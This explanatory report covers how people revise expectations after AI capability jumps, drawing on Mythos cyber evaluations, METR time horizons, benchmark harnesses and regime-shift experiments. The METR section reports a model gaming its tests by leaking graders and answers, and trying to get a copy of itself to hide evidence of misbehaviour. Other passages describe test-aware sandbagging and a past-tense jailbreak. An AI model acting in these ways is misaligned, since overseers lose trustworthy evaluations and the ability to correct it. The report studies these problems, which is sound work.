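# How AI developers, regulators and users revise expectations after a capability shift

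## What a capability shift is and whose expectations it upsets

A capability shift is a change in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is larger and faster than a given group of people expected. A capability is a kind of task that a system can complete with specified instructions, tools and an amount of computing per attempt. An expectation is a belief about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. People often hold expectations without putting them into words. For example, a manager who lets a program draft contracts but not send them has an expectation about its error rate, even if she can't name a figure.

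Because the definition refers to a group, the same event can be a capability shift for some people and not for others. Developers, the companies that build AI systems, need expectations to decide what to train and release, regulators need them to decide what to permit, and users need them to decide what to delegate. Each group's expectations depend partly on the others. A developer times a release partly by what it thinks regulators will tolerate and users will trust, and a regulator drafts rules for the systems it thinks developers are about to build.

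### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Mythos was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and its most striking skill was breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and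 Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar models.

These were a company's statements about its own product, and some readers discounted them. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects in particular to the claim that Mythos turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Anthropic's previous model. The test used an imitation of Firefox that lacked critical defences, so the 72% describes an easier target than the browser people use.

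Testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the broader claim firmer support. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos would get into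 a well-defended system.

### Who learned of it when

Anthropic's staff were the first to know, because early signs of very strong abilities appeared during training, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the announcement. The signs worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of the kind, before it opened an early version to its employees on 24 February. Outside evaluators learned next, when AISI, METR (a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided) and Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress) tested the model before the announcement.

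The public learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model with a small group of customers, and formally announced it twelve days later.

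Government officials learned about the model unevenly. Anthropic briefed senior people across the US government before the limited release, according to the Miami Herald. A company official told Axios that the briefings had included the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, and the federal standards institute, NIST (*Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026). Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that by 17 April the chief of staff was preparing to sound out Anthropic's chief executive. Despite the briefings, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA still had no access to the model, two weeks after Apple and JPMorganChase had joined the project as launch partners.

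### What a time horizon measures

The number that travelled furthest came from METR, on 8 May. METR's yardstick is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays human experts to try the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times; for the rest it relies on estimates or on times from its own checks. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which predicts the chance of success from the human time. If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve can take this form:

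p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the chance of success is one half. The exponent β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). The same curve therefore gives a shorter horizon when the reader requires a higher success rate.

The gap was wide for Mythos. METR tested an early version in March and put its 50% horizon at "at least 16hrs", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. METR says "at least" because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A commentator whom Mowshowitz also quotes puts the horizon at under four hours for 80% success and under five minutes for 99%. The 99% figure is weak evidence. METR declines to report a 99% horizon because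 measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The sixteen-hour figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to a colleague who knows the project. The tasks are also tidy, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

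### Was it a jump?

METR's graph caused alarm on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, argued that 50% is a low bar, that the graph covers only software tasks, and that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, using a method from educational testing that places test difficulty and test-takers' ability on one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

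Marcus's first two points hold, but the third has weaker support than it seems to. Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch had not published a score for Mythos when the argument began. The "on trend" reading was an outside estimate that converted scores from Anthropic's private version of the index to Epoch's scale. Yet the same company's data also suggested faster progress. By Todd's estimate, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic calculated that its rate of progress had risen to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where one puts the bend in the trend line. It added that the error bars were large because few existing tests are hard enough to measure a model at that level precisely.

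The evidence for a jump is better on the narrower question of hacking ability. AISI estimates its own time horizons for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The margin is hard to estimate because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. AISI drew no conclusion about whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

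An earlier analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, pooled the cyber tests available before AISI's May results and put the model only about three weeks ahead of trend. The difference probably has two causes. First, the pooled analysis drew its strongest evidence against a jump from CyberGym, a benchmark that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats as essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score so close to the maximum that even a much better model could barely score higher. Second, some of the first comparisons used an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through development), which was considerably weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. When AISI retested with a newer checkpoint, Mythos finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3, and completed a second simulation that it had failed the first time.

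In June, Epoch AI used harder tests to build a cyber-only index from about fifteen benchmarks. It placed the April version roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch was much less sure about progress in finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations rose to well over double their 2025 level in April and May, but Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and older models with that budget might have found many of the same bugs. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

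Epoch's June estimate deserves the most weight on cyber capability because it separates the two versions and includes tests on which models could still score higher. Mythos may well have been close to the line in general ability, but it was almost certainly above it in writing exploits.

### On trend and still a surprise

Even if Marcus was right that Mythos sat exactly on the trend line for general ability, plenty of people would still have had reason to be startled, because they may not have looked at the measurements for some time. AISI estimates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is about sevenfold growth in a year. A user who tested a model carefully last spring and has worked within the limits they found ever since will underestimate the horizon by a factor of about seven, even with no break in the trend.

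Steady progress can also look abrupt when people care about whether a whole task gets finished. In a simplified version of the 32-step attack, every step has the same independent chance of success and one failure ends the attempt. Raising the chance of success per step from 90% to 96% then raises the chance of completing the attack from about 3% to 27%. An engineer tracking individual steps would see a modest gain in reliability, while a bank tracking completed break-ins would see them go from rare to common. AISI's real figures partly resemble this, since the average rose from 16 steps to 22 while complete takeovers rose from none to three in ten.

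A result can also beat a trend without being much of a surprise. GPT-5.5 beat AISI's cyber trends, as Mythos had, but people who already knew about Mythos had less reason to be surprised. Whether a result fits a trend therefore doesn't settle whether it is a capability shift, which depends on whose expectations are meant.

Those expectations come from a mental model, a person's working picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. When a group has a shared mental model, its members interpret events alike and can predict what the others will do. In late April 2026, people were unlikely to have a shared mental model of Mythos. Engineers at some of Anthropic's partners had used it for more than a month, while CISA was relying on a briefing and nearly everyone else on news reports and a company's blog post.

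## Why the abilities of trained systems have to be discovered

An airline that buys a new aircraft gets a manual listing its range, payload and minimum landing speed. Engineers designed the aircraft to meet those figures and checked them in test flights before a regulator certified it. Conventional software gets less scrutiny, but programmers know what it is supposed to do because they wrote the instructions, and users can read what has changed in the release notes.

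A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules written by its makers. To train a language model, developers have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are mostly the strengths of its internal connections, to make the right token more likely. Later rounds of training reward useful answers. No one writes instructions for adding numbers or finding a flaw in a web browser. Training may produce those skills, and developers have to test the model to find out whether it did.

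The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that mature safety-critical industries often hold a system to a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists can't yet give robust assurances of that kind that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour or complete a task consistently. People have to infer what a system can do from tests, and the tests have faults that would make revising expectations hard even for a perfect reasoner.

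### Loss is easier to predict than skill

Developers can forecast one quantity fairly well: the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Loss falls as models grow, along a curve called a scaling law. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use this form as an illustration:

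L(N) = (N/c)^α

N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number. If α were −0.1, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a loss about 21% lower.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer can forecast it for the next model without knowing whether that model will be able to do long addition. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of skills that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and calls them emergent. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero while their training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 computing operations, and LaMDA's at about 10^23. A forecast based on GPT-3 would have underestimated the compute LaMDA needed by a factor of about five.

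Failures also misled people about what larger models of the same kind could do. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, a larger model trained with about eight times as much computing, later beat chance without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

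### How a smooth rise can look like a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sharpness came mostly from the scoring. If a task requires k tokens in a row to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly p^k. The formula treats errors as independent, which they admit isn't true, but it reproduces the published curves quite well. The simplified 32-step attack followed the same arithmetic. For a job with 20 steps, it gives:

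| Chance of success per step | Average steps right out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

A tester who counts only perfect answers records almost no successes until the model's success rate on each step reaches 0.90. Small tests exaggerate the effect. If the true success rate on the whole task is 1.2%, a test of 50 problems has a 56% chance of recording no successes. A model that has become about 14 times better at the whole task can therefore score zero, just as its predecessor did.

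To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues gave models from the GPT-3 family two arithmetic tasks. Performance improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong digits instead of requiring an exact answer. When they kept the exact-answer rule but added many more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

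Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which don't require a long, perfectly correct answer. Later work gives them some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two knowledge tests by the probability the model gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, and still found that performance rose sharply once training loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would fall below its threshold, though most people would call the last step a jump.

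*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments that trained models on addition with different random seeds, the numbers that set the arbitrary starting point of training, and tested them on longer sums. The results fell into clusters even under a continuous measure, so a developer could follow the same recipe twice and get the skill only once. That would make skills hard to forecast. The models were trained for one narrow task, however, so the finding may not carry over to frontier models.

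Scoring probably explains much, but not all, of the sharpness in the early examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent textbook, still describes the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up when the scoring rule, test items and prompt change, and if someone can find a mechanism inside the model. Bengio and colleagues take a middle position, that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and they note that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are.

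Whether abilities improve gradually or suddenly matters less for someone revising an expectation than it might seem, because a company that needs finished work will experience even gradual improvement as a jump. The company could anticipate the jump only by tracking partial progress, which requires access to the model's outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results for several model families that outsiders couldn't query.

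Older technologies also have thresholds. A steel column under a growing load stays almost straight until it buckles, but engineers can calculate the load at which this happens from the column's length, shape and stiffness. Nobody has an equivalent formula for when a language model will learn to write exploits.

### The same model, 62.7% and 99.9%

A trained model's score still depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what it can do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, provides an extreme example. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the same new model two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

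The gap came from the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. In the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned per move, from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. In the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning effort set to none. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

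OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed that such settings can make a very large difference.

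The lower score is still valid. ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how different companies' models compare under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. But comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the site had itself published. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement, but readers of the headline figure would have credited the new model with about 37 extra points that came from the change of harness.

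Because abilities have to be elicited, a failed test is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do some dangerous task, and its testers would elicit the ability 60% of the time if the model had it. If they try and fail, the probability falls only to 29% under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the testers would succeed 95% of the time, the same failure lowers it to 5%. The regulator rarely knows which kind of testers it has. Bengio and colleagues therefore say it is difficult to prove with high confidence that an AI system cannot perform a given task.

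A model that fails a task under one setup may succeed under another, just as a medicine that does nothing at one dose may work at another. Drug developers can try a handful of doses in sequence, but a tester can vary a model's prompts, tools, memory and computing budget in more combinations than anyone could run.

### Strong on one task, weak on its neighbour

A good result on one task also predicts performance on the next less reliably than people expect. In July 2025, AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Yet in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described models that miscount the objects in a picture, lose accuracy on a maths problem when someone adds an irrelevant sentence, or abandon a long web task because an advertisement pops up. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in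 the United States, but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

Researchers call this pattern jagged. Some of the particular gaps have probably closed since, but abilities that usually go together in people don't always go together in models. An employer doesn't bother to check whether someone who can solve an Olympiad problem can also count the chairs in a photograph, but a model may be able to do the first and not the second. GPT-5's uneven results on METR tasks of similar length fit the same pattern.

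After seeing one impressive answer or one silly mistake, a user may raise or lower their expectations of a system on all tasks, though a single answer is too little evidence for that. Testing each task separately is safer, but it takes time, and the results can depend on details that seem trivial. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training.

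Conventional tools are uneven too. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but can't spell. Its keys show what it does, though, while a chat window accepts any request without showing which ones the model will handle badly.

### When the instruments fail

Even a careful tester needs a test that can distinguish strong models from weak ones, and benchmarks become less useful for this as they saturate, with the best models scoring near the maximum. By early 2026, the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions that the smaller models Wei and colleagues examined had failed. ARC-AGI-3 is also saturated under one of its two harnesses, where Astra scores 99.9%.

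ARC Prize, which built ARC-AGI-3, also had to revise its expectations. It tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed to finish each level. It had predicted that this measure, action efficiency, would still separate people from AI even after models could solve the games, because a model might need far more exploration. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the result a step change but did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games also differ from most work, which has neither fixed rules nor definite goals.

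High scores can also be misleading. Models may have seen the test questions during training, and Bengio and colleagues say that most developers don't track or disclose whether this has happened. Models can sometimes use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Models with similar scores can also behave quite differently in use. In one study, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models.

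In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test failed because the model cheated so often. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the task, and did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it hid code in an interim submission to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

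METR had to decide how to count those attempts, and the decision changed everything:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven full-time working weeks. The interval became so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

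There may be no right way to count attempts in which a model cheats. A model that finds the answer key has shown some skill, but not the one the task was meant to test, and it might or might not have solved the task honestly. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, and it considered none of the three figures robust.

METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, citing the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, whose model it was assessing. The new measurement did little to change METR's expectation. That was reasonable because the test was unreliable, but it also means the test would have been poorly suited to detecting a real break from the trend.

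### Models that recognise a test

Cheating leaves traces, but a harder problem arises when a model behaves differently because something in the prompt or environment indicates a test. Bengio and colleagues say that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Experiments have also produced sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than it can elsewhere.

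METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol do a substantial amount of reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because the bad behaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, which suggested that worse tendencies would also be detected. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

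The reasoning is sound, but it makes test results harder to rely on. A well-behaved model will usually pass a safety test, but so will a badly behaved model that detects the test and behaves well during it. If both are about equally likely to pass, a pass is very weak evidence of which kind of model was tested. METR says that ruling out a badly behaved model of this kind would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

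Volkswagen deliberately put software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company's engineers could explain it because they had written the rule. A language model can also behave differently during a test without anyone having written such a rule, and current methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its internal workings are unreliable.

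### The model after the evaluation

Even an accurate test measures a model at only one moment. Developers keep training a model after its first evaluation, connect it to new tools and let it use more computing power per answer. Bengio and colleagues note that this extra computing power can raise a reasoning model's effective ability after its initial development. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score without further training.

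Results also depend on the version tested, as AISI found when it retested Mythos. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, the institute warned that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". A user who waits for a new product name before testing again could miss a jump. A new version may also introduce errors that the old one didn't make.

Abilities can also spread between models through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have made this work with as few as 1,000 examples. An assessment that a small, cheap model lacks a skill may therefore be out of date soon after a stronger model acquires it.

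Drug regulators have long collected reports of side effects after approving a drug, because trials can miss rare ones. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a one in four chance of including a case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Reports from different years can be combined because the drug still contains the compound tested in the trial. But an older report about an AI system may describe a different checkpoint, harness or computing budget from the current one, and the user reading it often cannot find out which.

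## How people tell a real change from noise

After a surprisingly good result from a sound test, people still have to decide whether AI progress has sped up or the result was luck. Faster progress would be a regime shift, meaning a change in the process that produces the evidence, but an unusual result from the old process can look just like one.

Companies have missed real changes and have also reacted to changes that never happened. In the late 1970s the American bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, brought out its own too late and lost its lead in the American market. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving into an X-ray-based manufacturing method, concluded that the industry's technology was changing and shifted significant resources to follow them, but the change never came. Massey and Wu (2005) describe both cases in *Detecting Regime Shifts* but don't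 rely on them much, because such mistakes are easy to identify in hindsight. They ran experiments in which they could calculate what people should have believed at the time.

### What the right answer depends on

Suppose a process may shift before the next piece of evidence arrives, and call the probability of that q. The evidence is a simple signal, either "change" or "no change", which is right with probability p. After one signal of change, Bayes' rule gives this belief that a shift has happened:

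belief = qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

The numerator is the chance that the process shifted and the signal correctly indicated it. The denominator adds the chance of a false alarm.

In a stable world with noisy signals, where q = 0.02 and p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.012 and false alarms add 0.392 to the denominator, so the belief should be about 3%. In an unstable world with precise signals, where q = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the same quantities are 0.18 and 0.08, so the belief should be about 69%. A person who answers 30% both times overreacts tenfold in the first case and underreacts badly in the second, so it would make little sense to call that person either jumpy or stubborn.

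The formula also works for a series of signals. If the belief so far is b, it rises to b + (1 − b)q before the next signal, because the process may have shifted in the meantime, and that figure takes the place of q. In the unstable, precise world, one signal of change is enough to make a shift more likely than not. In the stable, noisy world it takes seven in a row. Massey and Wu (2003), in *Understanding Under- and Over-Reaction*, work out what someone should believe after seeing "no change", "change", "change":

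| Chance of a shift per period | Signals right 60% of the time | Signals right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 63% | 97% |

### Three experiments with urns

Massey and Wu suspected that people's answers would be much closer together than those in the table, because people focus on the signal and give too little weight to how reliable it is and how often change occurs. They called this the system-neglect hypothesis.

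The idea came from earlier work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. Suppose a coin is biased 70% towards one side, and you have to guess which. The odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. Four heads in five tosses is a surplus of three, which makes the odds about 13 to 1 that the coin favours heads. Thirty-two heads in 60 tosses is a surplus of four, which makes them about 30 to 1. People find the five tosses more convincing because they are impressed by the high proportion of heads and give too little weight to the number of tosses.

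In Massey and Wu's experiments, a computer drew balls from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before any draw, it could switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. The screen showed participants the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix of colours, which ranged from 60/40 to 90/10.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched 18 sequences of ten balls and stated the probability of a switch after each ball. They could gain or lose up to ten cents per answer. In the most unstable and precise condition, a blue ball should have raised the typical answer by 23 percentage points but raised it by only 12. In the most stable and noisy condition, it should have raised the answer by about six points but raised it by two. By this measure, which uses medians, people underreacted in almost every condition, and by much more where a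 strong response was justified. When Massey and Wu used averages instead, people overreacted in half of the twelve conditions, most of all in the stable, noisy one. Both results are consistent with the hypothesis, which predicts only where people will overreact more, or underreact less, than in other conditions.

Random error could produce a similar pattern. If the right answer is 97%, careless people will mostly miss on the low side because there is little room above it. To address this, Massey and Wu's second experiment gave 32 students sequences for which the right answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, the right answer was 41% for three red balls followed by three blue ones in a fairly stable, noisy system. It was also 41% for four reds with two blues scattered among them in an unstable system with more precise signals. Random error should have affected both equally.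 Instead, people gave higher answers when the balls looked more like a change but the system made a change less likely. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons went in the predicted direction.

In the third experiment, 50 people earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have begun predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable, noisy condition, they began when the true probability of a switch averaged 11%. In the most unstable, precise condition, they waited until it averaged 90%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than a perfect Bayesian would have.

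Massey and Wu found that people overreacted more when they had to choose between red and blue than when they had to state a probability. They suggest that someone who reports a number starts from their last number and adjusts it too little, whereas a choice between two colors leaves no room for a small adjustment. Similarly, an analyst who revises an AI forecast every month might move too slowly, while a manager deciding whether to buy an AI tool might change course too often on the same news.

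### Whether practice helps

The participants in the 2005 study faced new odds in almost every sequence, so they had little chance to learn how any one system behaved. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students 20 sequences from a single system and told them after every sequence when the switch had happened. The students still earned about 15% less than a perfect Bayesian would have. Their earnings relative to that standard improved significantly in only three of the twelve conditions, all with the most precise signals. Even in the last four sequences, 40 of 48 comparisons between conditions went in the direction that system neglect predicts.

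What improvement there was came mainly from less underreaction to precise signals. By one measure, overreaction to noisy signals got slightly worse.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how consistent the feedback was. They worked out which adjustments would have earned the most on one sequence and then applied them to the others. In one example with precise signals and rare switches, those adjustments earned an average of 76 cents out of a possible 80. In another, with less precise signals and more frequent switches, they earned an average of only 22 cents and lost as much as 64 cents on a single sequence. A student who adopted the adjustments that worked best on one sequence would therefore have done badly on many of the others. The feedback in the laboratory was also prompt and unambiguous, whereas elsewhere people often find out late, or never find out for certain, whether they were right.

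Li and colleagues cite studies that found similar patterns in tasks closer to business, including pricing and demand forecasting, where conditions change continuously. In the pricing study, Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) asked people to set prices when a regime shift was looming, so the result doesn't depend on asking for probabilities.

In a brain-imaging study also called *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2025) estimated how much people understate differences in the chance of a change. The 30 people in the main experiment knew the true chance of a switch but behaved as if 1% were 3.7% and 10% were 6.5%, so they treated a tenfold difference as less than twofold. They also understated differences in how reliable the signals were. How badly a person misjudged the chance of change was unrelated to how badly they misjudged reliability, and sensitivity to each was associated with activity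 in different brain networks. Someone who has learned to discount a weak benchmark may therefore still have a poor sense of how often the field changes.

It is less clear why people compress the odds. In comments published with the final version, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a reviewer pointed out that participants might pull each stated probability towards the average they had seen during the experiment, shade their answers towards 50%, or struggle with numerical probabilities. The authors replied that the 2005 experiments had addressed these possibilities. This answers the point about 50% well, because the matched sequences held the right answer constant, but it is less convincing on averages. Better evidence on averages comes from Li and colleagues, whose students each saw only one set of odds and so had no other values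 in the experiment to average. These students still showed the pattern, though somewhat more weakly.

### When the old picture left no room for the event

Everyone in the urn experiments also knew from the start that a blue urn existed, so they didn't face the harder problem of recognizing a change they had thought impossible. If q is zero in the formula, the belief stays at zero whatever the evidence. Someone who had ruled out the possibility that a program could write working exploits could not use Bayes' rule to revise that belief, even after a program wrote one.

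Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule for revising beliefs after unexpected news. A person follows Bayes' rule if they had given the news a probability above some threshold. Otherwise, they reconsider all the models they might have held, update their confidence in each, and adopt the most likely one.

Suppose an analyst is 90% confident in a model of slow progress and 10% confident in a model of fast progress, and plans using the slow one. Then something happens that had a 1% chance under the slow model and a 40% chance under the fast one. If she reconsiders her model whenever it gave an event less than a 5% chance, she compares 0.9 × 0.01 with 0.1 × 0.4, finds the fast model more than four times as likely, and switches to it entirely. An ordinary Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would put 82% on the fast model and keep 18% on the slow one. The analyst's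 plans can therefore stay much the same through a year of mildly surprising news and then change completely in a day. Ortoleva designed this rule partly to account for evidence that people overreact to news they had thought possible but very unlikely.

The standard objection to breaking Bayes' rule by switching models is that it leaves a person open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Weinstein (2012) shows in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that the losses stay small if the switches are rare. This offers some reassurance to an analyst who has discarded her model once, but it doesn't apply if she does so after every major release.

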